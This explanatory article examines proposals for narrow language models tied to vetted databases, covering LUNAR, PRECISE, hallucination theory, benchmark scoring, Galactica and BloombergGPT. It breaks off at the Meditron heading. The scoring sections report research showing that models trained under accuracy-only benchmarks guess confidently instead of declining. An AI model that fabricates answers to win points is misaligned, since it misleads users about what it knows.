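# Small language models tied to vetted databases as an alternative to general chatbots

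## The proposal and what "small" means in it

A language model is a program that learns from text to predict the next piece of text, and one that predicts well enough can answer questions in ordinary language. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large models and take questions on any subject. Some economists and computer scientists would prefer narrow systems, each of which answers questions in one field and draws on a curated database. Named people or institutions select, check and update the database's contents. A narrow system for nurses might answer from current clinical guidelines and the hospital's own drug list, show the passage each answer is based on, and decline a question about tax law.

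People often call such products "small language models", but "small" can mean several things. The model may have few parameters, the numbers it learns in training. It may also have learned from a modest amount of text, consult a short list of documents, or take only a few kinds of question. A system can have any of these properties without the others, so evidence about one may not apply to the rest.

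### What the advocates ask for

The most prominent advocate is the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics and came to the idea through productivity figures. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which circulated from 2024, put AI's contribution to US productivity at roughly 0.7% over ten years, based on an estimate that AI could profitably perform only about 5% of tasks. Walsh explains the reasoning in *A new look at the economics of AI*, an MIT summary of the paper. AI has done best at tasks where an action leads directly to an outcome and success is easy to measure. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder, and so is much of the work of electricians, plumbers, nurses and teachers. Acemoglu argued that these workers need "real-time, context-dependent and reliable information", and he thought it an open question whether supplying it takes a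 model that can also write sonnets.

Acemoglu's recurring example is an electrician who faces a short circuit and does not know how to trace it. In Walsh's account, the tools of 2024 were not reliable enough to help because of fabrication, meaning confident statements that are false or that their cited sources do not support. Most papers call this hallucination. On a later panel, Acemoglu faulted "one-size-fits-all" models and asked for domain-specific data, reliability and awareness of the task (reported in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn't just happen. Companies need to act*). In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that he wanted a tool that distils the best research in a field, ignores the worst, and lets the user question it. He blames the business models of large vendors for the lack of such a tool.

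The most detailed design is a hypothetical assistant for aircraft mechanics, described in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). A mechanic would upload diagnostic data, photographs and field notes from the aircraft bay. The assistant would then ask further questions, recommend tests and procedures, advise on regulations and fill in the paperwork. It would be trained on basic engineering, technical information on the relevant aircraft and a very large set of cases that experienced mechanics have encountered in the field.

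Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), points out that nobody designs a single vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people and helicopters over land and sea. In the same interview, which the AI Now Institute published ahead of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, she uses speech recognition to show what goes wrong with general models. Older programs misheard words, but Whisper, a general OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates, sometimes invents them. In one case she cites, it turned a remark that someone was wearing a necklace into a sentence about a man with a "terror knife" who had killed people. Gebru attributes the problem to the lack of the constrained input and defined output that speech recognition used to have.

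Gebru wants many small organisations, each curating data for its own community, to pool their tools behind a common interface. Her examples are Te Hiku Media, which works on Māori, Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP, which works on Ghanaian ones. All three have kept going, although investors told some of them to close. DAIR's *Many models for many people* describes the aim as task-specific models rather than "one giant model for everything". Her argument gives only limited support to anyone building a small chatbot, though, because she rejects the idea of ChatGPT with fewer resources and asks why people need chatbots at all.

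*Small-model approach could be more effective*, a March 2025 magazine article from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, quotes the lecturer Martin Rajman, who proposes limiting the data that goes into a model so that it serves one application well instead of trying to answer everything. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, a list that runs to January 2036, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects sensible deployments to depend on language models that can explain which data led to which outputs, with other mechanisms to keep them "boxed in". According to Brooks, nobody has invented those mechanisms for most applications. Acemoglu (2023) made a similar proposal in a presentation to the US president's council of science advisers, calling for "legible AI" that attaches a reliability score and accurate source information to what it produces.

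### How a language model comes by an answer

During training, the model takes a passage, predicts the next piece of it, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts its parameters to make the right piece slightly more probable. It does this an enormous number of times. Only the parameters remain after training, and they hold a compressed trace of the text, including many facts, but not a stored copy of it. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the process.

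A large model working from its parameters doesn't look anything up when it answers a question, so the EPFL article is wrong to liken it to a reader who leafs through every book in the Library of Congress. This is also why the model fabricates. If its training text stated a fact many times, the most probable continuation is usually true. If the text stated the fact once or never, the model still produces a probable continuation in the same fluent style, but it may be false. A typical example is an invented court judgment with a believable name and date.

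A model can also answer from text included in its input. Each prediction depends on the entire input, so if the input contains a guideline that sets a maximum dose of 40 milligrams, "40" becomes by far the most likely number in an answer about the maximum dose. The model still uses its parameters to interpret the text, but the fact comes from the guideline. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates this. If a student asks a university's chatbot whether she can retake a failed exam, a search program finds the two relevant articles in the university's rules and adds them to the model's input with her question. The model then writes its answer from them. This can still fail if the search returns the wrong article, or if the model misreads the right one or fills a gap from its parameters.

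Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on ten thousand of its own discharge letters so that the model picks up their vocabulary and layout. This changes the model's parameters but doesn't provide Brooks's kind of traceability, because the model's answers can't be traced to a source document. When a guideline changes, the old version stays in the parameters until someone trains the model again.

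University rules and discharge letters are unstructured data, free text in which the answer may appear anywhere and in any wording. Structured data sits in tables with defined fields, such as unemployment rates by country and year, and a formal query can fetch one exact cell. A language model can turn "What was unemployment in Spain in 2019?" into such a query, a technique called text-to-SQL after the standard query language. The model may pick the wrong column or year, but it cannot make up the figure if the program prints the cell itself.

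### Four properties under one word

**Few parameters.** Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "small", but that the new small models have at most around 10 billion parameters, while the large ones of the time used hundreds of billions. Ten billion is therefore a workable cutoff. The number of parameters determines how much computing each answer takes, and so whether a model can run on a laptop or phone. This can also protect privacy, since a question processed on the device need not be sent to anyone else's server. EPFL mistakenly attributes the low running cost to smaller datasets, but a model with a given number of parameters needs about the same computing per word whatever data it was trained on. Edwards's *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Fortune, 2025) similarly conflates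 size, specialisation and price.

A low parameter count does not make a model narrow or truthful. Gebru uses Whisper as her example of a giant model, but its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Sheer size therefore does not explain the terror knife error. Her criticism holds up better when applied to undefined tasks and indiscriminate data.

**Curated training data.** Here experts choose the text that shapes the parameters, as with the aircraft mechanics' field cases and, according to EPFL, its medical model Meditron. "High-quality data" is not always chosen by experts, however. The computer scientist Zico Kolter told Quanta Magazine that small models do well because they learn from high-quality data and not from "the messy stuff". That data often comes from a larger model, which generates clean examples to train the smaller one, a method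 called knowledge distillation. Nurses or electricians may not have checked any of it. A small model trained this way also inherits traits from the general model that its advocates hoped to replace.

**Curated sources at answer time.** In this case the model can be any size and trained on any data, but the sources it uses to answer a question are restricted. EPFL's article mostly uses "small" in this sense. It says that size "usually refers to the dataset they draw from" and gives RAG as the technical term. It then recommends pairing the limited dataset with a chatbot trained on a great deal of text, because such a chatbot can connect one piece of information with another. The small language model of the headline is therefore a large language model that draws on a small dataset. The article gives Meditron as its example of RAG, but later describes it as Meta's general model Llama with additional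 training on selected medical texts, which is fine-tuning.

**Permission to decline.** Abstention means that a system refuses a question when it lacks the data or the confidence to answer it. It does not depend on a model's size, since developers can build it into a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its day, and can leave it out of a tiny one. Abstention reduces coverage, the share of users' questions that the system answers. If one system answers all of 100 questions and gets eight wrong, while another answers 40 and gets one wrong, the second has a lower error rate (2.5% against 8%) but leaves 60 questions unanswered. Reporting only the error rate hides this loss of coverage. Acemoglu's reliability scores are a milder option, since the user still gets the doubtful answer, with a warning.

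### The argument as a set of premises

With these properties apart, the case for narrow systems becomes a chain of claims that evidence can support or break one at a time.

1. In fields where a wrong answer does harm, general chatbots fabricate too often for a professional to rely on them.
2. Experts can collect what practitioners in a field need to know, check it and keep it current.
3. A system that answers from such a collection fabricates less than a model that answers from its parameters.
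4. The system can show where each statement comes from, and users are then able to catch the errors that remain.
5. The system can recognise questions that the collection does not cover and decline them, while still answering enough to be useful.
6. Since the facts sit in the collection, a model with few parameters can do the rest.
7. The resulting product serves its users better than a frontier model that can search the same collection or the open web.

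Someone can accept the first five claims and reject the sixth, as EPFL in effect does when it advises using a large model. Advocates rarely state the sixth claim explicitly, but a hospital that already has a general chatbot is deciding whether to accept it.

Some advocates demand less reliability than they first appear to. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that replaces a worker must be nearly flawless, but one that assists a worker need not be, just as a stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnosis without being infallible. But a stethoscope does not produce fluent, mistaken diagnoses. An expert may notice when an assistant does, but Acemoglu and colleagues expect their aircraft assistant to be particularly useful to junior mechanics, who are the least likely to notice its mistakes.

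Experts may have trouble writing down what matters. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay from Northeastern University, uses invoice coding as an example to argue that the most important knowledge almost never appears on the document or in public training data. That is a good reason to expect general models to do badly at such work, but also to expect trouble building the database, because somebody first has to get the unwritten knowledge out of people's heads.

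Narrowing also limits unforeseen uses, which an accuracy test does not measure. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans interprets Acemoglu's answer to AI's dangers as "walls on use", with AI confined to safe domains. He objects that this stops experimentation and leaves any that remains to a few. He thinks most present uses of AI would never have come about under such a rule. The exchange concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, which are very different from a reference tool for nurses, and Gans acknowledges an interest as someone with an AI start-up. Still, his objection partly applies here, because a curated collection covers only the questions that its curators foresaw.

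One objection to the whole proposal is that a model needs broad training to understand questions even in a narrow field. An electrician might type "half the lights dim when the kettle goes on, old house", but the wiring manual has an entry on voltage drop under load and none on kettles. Matching the two takes some knowledge of kettles, old houses and how people describe faults, none of which is in the manual. Quanta Magazine gives a more general version of the argument, that more parameters make a model better at finding patterns and connections, though it also reports that some researchers think a small, targeted model will serve many users just as well. Even the imaginary aircraft assistant, with its photographs, field notes and regulatory forms, seems to need broad training.

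Scientists have had both kinds of tool for some years and use them side by side. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists used general language models for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own discipline. Many of the paper's authors work at Google, which sells a general model. The specialised models include programs like AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does not answer questions in words, so the finding supports the case for Gebru's task-specific tools more than the case for small chatbots tied to vetted databases. To settle the dispute over chatbots, a researcher would have to give a small model and a large one the same passages and questions,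 and count each one's errors and refusals.

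## Systems that look up an answer or decline: LUNAR, PRECISE and the theory of fabrication

People were querying vetted databases in plain English half a century before ChatGPT. The programs they used contained no language model, so their record shows what a curated database can do without a large model's broad training. It also shows why that training is useful, because users kept phrasing questions in ways the programmers had not foreseen.

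### LUNAR and the Moon rocks

After Apollo 11 returned in 1969, chemical analyses of its Moon rocks went into a NASA computer database that few geologists could use. To find the average aluminium content of high-alkali rocks, someone had to write a Fortran program and know that the database coded aluminium as AL203 and those rocks as "Type A". *Solving the Problem of Meaning* (Johnson, 1985) recounts that in 1970 NASA asked William Woods, a computer scientist at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, for a program that would accept the question as one geologist might put it to another.

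*Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes the resulting system, LUNAR, in detail. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words, a table of chemical analyses with 13,000 entries and an index to the scientific literature. A parser worked out the grammar of a question, an interpreter turned the result into a formal query, and a retrieval program ran the query on the table.

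One of Woods's examples is "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" The parser goes through the words, trying a pattern such as "article, adjective, noun" and backing up when the next word doesn't fit. It produces a tree in which "that contain rubidium" describes the samples. The interpreter then looks up rules for the main word of each phrase. The rule for "contain" yields `(CONTAIN X13 (QUOTE RB))`, where X13 stands for any sample and RB is the database's code for rubidium. The words "modal" and "concentration" together select a rule that fetches the table lines giving the amount of plagioclase, a mineral, in the sample as a whole. The rule for "average" wraps an averaging function around everything. The finished query is a short program that finds all the samples with rubidium, averages their plagioclase figures and prints the result.

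Every figure LUNAR printed therefore came from the table or from arithmetic on it, and anyone who could read the query could see which samples were used. LUNAR could still answer a different question from the one the geologist meant. If a question about modal concentrations named no sample, for instance, LUNAR applied a rule that filled in "every sample". In "the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", "for all major elements" could grammatically modify either "breccias" (a type of rock) or "analysis", and the program needed some knowledge of geology to choose.

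Woods's team demonstrated LUNAR at the Second Annual Lunar Science Conference in January 1971, for an hour or two a day over three days. Geologists made 111 requests, with no instructions on how to phrase them. LUNAR answered 78% correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% failed because the parser or the interpreter could not handle them. The team limited requests to questions about the contents of the database and excluded comparatives, which LUNAR did not yet handle. The 78% therefore applies only to questions within LUNAR's field, and the figures do not separate questions it rejected from those it misread.

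Geologists also had a good idea of what such a database would contain, whereas a graduate student in psychology had to ask five questions before he found one that LUNAR could handle, according to Johnson. One of his attempts, "What is the average weight of all your samples?", failed because the grammar did not cover "all your", the database held no weights, and the program had no concept of owning a sample. The team had deliberately kept LUNAR's task small. Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* quotes the team's final report, in which the researchers set aside questions that call for judgment, such as whether the Moon has a hot core, and wrote of the scientist that "we are trying to aid him in this task—not replace him". Acemoglu makes much the same case for AI tools today. LUNAR was never fully tested in everyday use.

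### PRECISE and the questions it could prove it understood

When a system misreads a question, the user may never notice that the answer is wrong. Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, set out to build a system that would never misread a question, even if it had to decline to answer some. They compared an unreliable interface to a computer mouse that usually works but sometimes sends the pointer to a random spot.

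Their program, PRECISE, relies on a class of questions that they call "semantically tractable". Roughly, these are questions in which the program can account for every word. A database consists of tables, columns and values, and PRECISE builds its dictionary automatically from their names, adding synonyms from a general word list. It ignores words like "the" and "a", and accepts a question only if it can match the remaining words to the database under these conditions:

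- each word or phrase matches one distinct table, column or value, and no word is left over;
- each column that the question names has its own value in the question;
- each table that the question names goes with a column or value belonging to that table;
- the question contains a word such as "what" or "which" that marks the missing value.

Suppose a user asks "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" of a table of jobs with columns for description, platform and company. "HP" could be a company or a type of computer. "System" is a synonym for the platform column, which therefore needs a value. If HP filled that place, "Unix" would have nowhere to go, because it can only be a platform. HP must be the company, and "what" then stands for the job's description. PRECISE finds this solution by treating the match as a network of pipes and looking for the greatest possible flow: three units get through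 if HP is the company and only two if it is the platform. It then writes the query:

`SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM JOB WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix'`

Sometimes PRECISE finds two valid readings of a question. "Systems analyst jobs in Austin" could mean jobs with that title, or analyst jobs in the area of systems, so PRECISE lets the user choose. Popescu and colleagues prove that the program finds all the valid readings of every tractable question and no invalid ones, and that it rejects every other question. The proof assumes that the dictionary and grammatical analysis are correct, so a wrong synonym could still lead to a wrong query. It also doesn't guarantee that the data is accurate. If a restaurant has changed its opening hours and nobody has updated the table, PRECISE will report the old ones.

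The researchers tested PRECISE on several hundred questions students had written for three databases, comparing its queries with ones an expert had written by hand. It answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about US geography, all correctly. The geography questions it declined included one about the neighbourhoods of Chicago, because "neighborhood" was not in its dictionary, and one about the population density of major cities, because the database gave densities only for states.

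A rival system that had learned from example questions answered slightly more questions than PRECISE but got some wrong. Microsoft's commercial product, English Query, answered fewer and made far more errors, even though an undergraduate had spent over 15 hours per database customising it. Both rivals skipped words they could not interpret, which is dangerous because a program that skips "not" in "Which downtown restaurants are not French?" lists the French ones. When the researchers collected 70 new questions per database from graduate students, the learning system's precision fell by 5.6% on average, while PRECISE still made no errors.

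These were small, tidy databases, and the questions had exact answers. A follow-up, *PRECISE on ATIS* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004), reported 93.8% accuracy on a standard set of questions about air travel, though that figure does not separate refusals from errors. Even so, PRECISE meets two of the advocates' demands, because it detects questions its collection does not cover and still answers most questions. It uses a strict matching rule and no large model, although it relies on a statistical parser, trained on example sentences, to analyse each question's grammar. Modern text-to-SQL systems use a language model for the translation, which handles far looser wording but lacks PRECISE's proof. PRECISE could only ask the electrician whose lights dim when the kettle goes on to rephrase the question.

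### Why error-free training text still produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why training a language model only on true statements would not guarantee the same reliability. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. The paper opens with a test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

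Their argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test that presents plausible statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods, and asks which are which. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and we can count a statement as "true" when that probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

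error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies of statements. Training on next-word prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large mismatch could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

For example, suppose the model has to name a certain woman's birthday, which the training text never mentions. One date is true and 364 are false, but the model has no information to tell them apart, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so on the test the model rejects every date, including the true one. It classifies all the false statements correctly and all the true ones incorrectly, an error rate of one half. The formula doubles this rate and subtracts 1/364, which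 gives a minimum error rate of 99.7% when the model names a date. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

A model that has seen enough text can tell a misspelt word from a correct one because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For facts like these, the researchers derive a more specific minimum fabrication rate from the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, for instance in an obituary, a model trained only to predict the next word should fabricate answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The singleton rate estimates how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, so the facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays mentioned so far belong to people who came up only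 once, roughly a fifth of future questions will concern people who have not come up at all.

The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter when there is little data. With a singleton rate of 20% and negligible δ, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion training examples but only about 8% for a million. The theorem also treats the training text as a random sample of what people ask. A drug handbook that lists every drug once has a singleton rate of 100% and may leave nothing out, so the theorem does not show that a model trained on a complete handbook must fabricate.

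Language models are also notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, even though titles should have a low singleton rate because authors and libraries repeat them in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the fault lies in how a neural network stores titles, and note that it is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. That is a good reason to keep facts in a database, where a program can look them up, even when the training text is clean.

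### The machine that cannot fabricate

Fabrication is not inevitable, since, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that never fabricates would be easy to build. It would look up answers to questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" in a database, work out sums like 3 + 8 with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

This machine avoids the theorem's minimum error rate because it isn't built to imitate the full range of human text. Its δ is large, and it would be very poor at predicting language in general. A model that only repeated passages from its error-free training text, or one that always said "I don't know", would avoid the minimum in the same way. The minimum applies to a model that has learned to predict text well and has had no further training. Developers can train such a model afterwards to decline to answer.

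PRECISE is more capable than this machine because it accepts any wording that it can fully match and does not need a fixed list of questions. Both avoid fabrication by limiting which questions they answer. Staff questions at hospitals and law firms will be less straightforward than asking for the chemical symbol for gold, so these organizations would have to find out how many of them such a system could answer.

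### Why "I don't know" loses marks

After next-word training, developers train their models further, partly to reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer (or each part of it) right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer earns nothing. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that always admits it is unsure, and developers who choose between versions by test score will tend to choose the one that guesses.

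OpenAI's post on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model therefore scores higher on accuracy alone, despite making almost three times as many errors.

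The researchers propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants. A model with a probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and if t is 90%, it loses 9. At the 75% threshold, a model with 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. With 70% confidence it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline.

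Even a penalty of 1 point per error reverses the ranking in the OpenAI figures. Over 100 questions, o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4. With a 3-point penalty, the scores are −201 and −56. A system that declined every question would score 0 and beat both, so even the more cautious model answers far too often for a setting where errors are serious.

The scoring rule lets a buyer decide how much coverage to give up to avoid errors. In the Nature paper's example, an invented acronym does little harm compared with an invented weight limit for a lift. A hospital could set a high confidence threshold for doses and a lower one for the canteen menu. The claim that benchmarks explain why fabrication persists is less certain than the mathematics because it depends on how developers respond to incentives. OpenAI also has an interest in an explanation that puts much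 of the blame on the industry's tests. Its GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declines to answer half the time, shows that a company can train a cautious model while the old benchmarks are still in use.

### Whether small models know their limits

OpenAI also says that it "can be easier for a small model to know its limits". It gives the example of a question in Māori, which a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is.

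The company offers this as an illustration and reports no experiment. The illustration depends on the model having learned nothing about the subject, which is rare in the products that advocates have in mind. A small model for nurses would have learned some pharmacology, so, like the model with some Māori, it would have to judge drug by drug whether it has learned enough to answer. Ignorance alone also does not make a model decline, since developers have to train it to do so. Both models in OpenAI's comparison are "mini" versions, so size cannot explain why one declined 52% of the questions and the other 1%.

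OpenAI adds that being "calibrated" takes much less computation than being accurate. A weather forecaster who always announces the yearly average chance of rain is calibrated, because the forecasts match the weather over the year, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A small model could be as well calibrated as a larger one, but it would decline many questions that the larger model would get right. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the small model might still score higher if the larger one guesses as often as o4-mini did.

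### How often general models fabricate

For the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models from 2025 at their default settings. The questions cover fairly obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, so the error rates are much higher than a user would see with everyday questions. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives approximate percentages, worked out from the published scores with and without a penalty for errors.

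| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard cut Gemini's errors by about two thirds but lowered its accuracy by 10 points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave it out. It works without a curated database or a smaller model, so general models can gain some of the caution that advocates expect from narrow systems by using some extra computing. This is not enough for high-stakes work, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguard was still wrong on more than a third of the questions it answered.

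Telling the models the penalty in advance made them decline more often. Without the safeguard, however, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question.

A newer model shows the same pattern. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, with a hallucination rate of 86%. Since the two figures add up to more than 100%, the 86% makes sense as a share of the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. On that reading, it answered about 37 questions in 100 wrongly and declined about 6. The site calls this outcome structurally inevitable, but Kalai and his co-authors argue that a model can learn to decline.

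Web search helps models answer questions about published facts. The SimpleQA scores above seem to come from models working mainly from their parameters, because OpenAI notes that some models get close to 100% on such simple tests, most plausibly the ones that can look things up. A general model with a search tool already does part of what a narrow system does, although it searches the open web rather than a collection that experts have checked. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced fabrication, but they expect two kinds of error to remain. When the search finds nothing useful, such as for an unpublished birthday, the model must still guess or decline, and ordinary scoring still favours guessing. Other errors don't come from missing facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A database entry would not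 have corrected this error, which probably arose because the model processes text in chunks of several letters.

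## Models trained on curated text: Galactica, BloombergGPT and Meditron

Clean training text does not guarantee true answers, as Kalai and his co-authors proved, but it may still help in practice. Three large projects give some idea of how much. Meta trained Galactica on science, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on finance, and EPFL and Yale trained Meditron on medicine. Unlike clinical products that search the medical literature for each question, all three normally answer from their parameters, so they test the effect of curated training data separately from that of searching curated sources.

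### Three ways to put chosen text into a model

The most expensive method is training from scratch. The parameters start as random numbers, so the model must learn everything, including grammar, from the developer's text. A capable model needs many billions of tokens of text, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Meta and Bloomberg both used this method.

Continued pretraining, the method used for Meditron, takes a general model that someone else has trained and trains it further to predict the next word in documents from one field. The model can already process ordinary English, which saves most of the training cost, but it can also keep errors from the general text. People often call this fine-tuning, but fine-tuning usually involves only a few hundred or a few thousand examples and may change only a small share of the parameters.

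### Galactica

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) asked whether they could build a working language model from a collection whose contents they deliberately chose, as the builders of older expert systems had done. The collection held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from about 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest was computer code, reference works and databases of proteins and chemicals, and filtered web pages made up 1%. The team trained five versions, with between 125 million and 120 billion parameters, each on about four passes through the collection.

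The collection helped with scientific knowledge. The largest Galactica correctly wrote out 68.2% of 434 well-known equations when given their names, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The version with 6.7 billion parameters got 41.7%, while OPT and BLOOM, two general models with about 175 billion parameters each, got 8.9% and 21.4%. This is good evidence that a small model can beat much larger ones in its own field if it is trained on the right text.

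Citations were harder. The team had marked every reference in the training papers so that Galactica could learn to supply references itself. They then tested it on 1,869 places in unseen papers where a citation belonged. The largest version named the right paper 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search program they tried, and they suggested that language models might one day replace search for finding citations. But a search program returns a real paper even when it fails, whereas Galactica writes a title piece by piece and can cite a paper that doesn't exist. Some of its wrong answers will have been real, relevant papers that the original author didn't cite, so 63.4% is not a fabrication rate.

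The largest version of Galactica also got only 26% correct on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. OPT got 21% and BLOOM 19%. Since Galactica's training data was carefully chosen, Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data alone could not explain why language models do poorly on this test.

Meta put a public demo of Galactica online in November 2022. Users soon posted fluent, authoritative-sounding articles it had generated, which were full of false statements and cited invented papers under the names of real scientists. Meta withdrew the demo after three days. Taylor and colleagues had written that a way of verifying output was "critical for production applications" and that fine-grained facts would probably need retrieval. They had left retrieval out to see how well the model could do with its parameters alone.

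### Why rare facts are hard to recall

If a thousand papers state a fact, training on them adjusts a model's parameters in the same direction a thousand times. A fact in a single footnote produces only a few small adjustments, and later passages partly undo them because they change the same parameters. Experts who vet a collection can remove false statements, but rare true statements remain rare.

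Galactica's other test results fit this account. One test was to name the constellation containing a given galaxy cluster, which usually can't be worked out from a name like "Abell 370". The largest Galactica got 24.2% right and OPT got 21.7%, so Galactica's training collection gave it little advantage here, though it had given an enormous one on famous equations. The smallest Galactica got 6.7%. The smaller versions were also more biased towards citing popular papers, and the largest still had some of this bias.

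Size therefore helps a model retain rare facts. This is a problem for anyone who wants a small model to memorize a specialist field, because nurses and electricians often consult reference tools about things that come up rarely.

### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg sells financial data and news, and has collected financial documents for forty years. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a model with 50 billion parameters, five times the cutoff for a small model. They trained it on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text so that it would do well on finance without losing general ability.

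The financial half of BloombergGPT's training data was less thoroughly vetted than Bloomberg's name might suggest. Web pages from sites that Bloomberg picked as financially relevant made up 82% of it, company filings 4%, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis just over 1%. Choosing good websites is a form of curation, but nobody checked each statement on them, which would have been impossible at this scale.

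Training BloombergGPT took 53 days on 512 processors. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial models, estimates that this used 0.65 million processor hours and cost about $2.67 million.

On five public tests of financial language, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 out of 100, while BLOOM, which has three and a half times as many parameters, averaged 54.4. On Bloomberg's internal tests, in which models judged whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and no other model tested scored above 36. Financial training should help with these judgments, because a headline like "Company to cut 10,000 jobs" sounds like bad news to a general reader, but investors may welcome it. In the hardest public test, models had to answer a series of questions about tables in earnings reports. BloombergGPT did best there too, but it still got more than half of the answers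 wrong.

Wu and colleagues ran these tests only on BloombergGPT and three open general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as their paper. When other researchers ran GPT-4 on the public tests later in 2023, it beat BloombergGPT's published scores on most of them, including the one on earnings reports. BloombergGPT still scored higher at identifying the names of people and organisations.

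Financial facts also go out of date. Wu and colleagues tested BloombergGPT's knowledge by asking it to name the chief executives of several companies. For Silicon Valley Bank it answered Greg Becker, which they counted as correct. The bank collapsed in March 2023, the month the paper came out, and Becker lost the job. The model's training documents stopped in July 2022, and *FinGPT* points out that retraining such a model is costly.

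Another use avoids this problem. Bloomberg's customers can fetch data with a formal query language that is powerful but hard to learn. After seeing three examples, BloombergGPT turned "Tesla price" into

`get(px_last) for(['TSLA US Equity'])`

As in text-to-SQL, the price comes from the database, so it is as current as the database. Wu and colleagues give only a few examples and no error rate, so it isn't clear how often the model writes the wrong query.

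### Meditron

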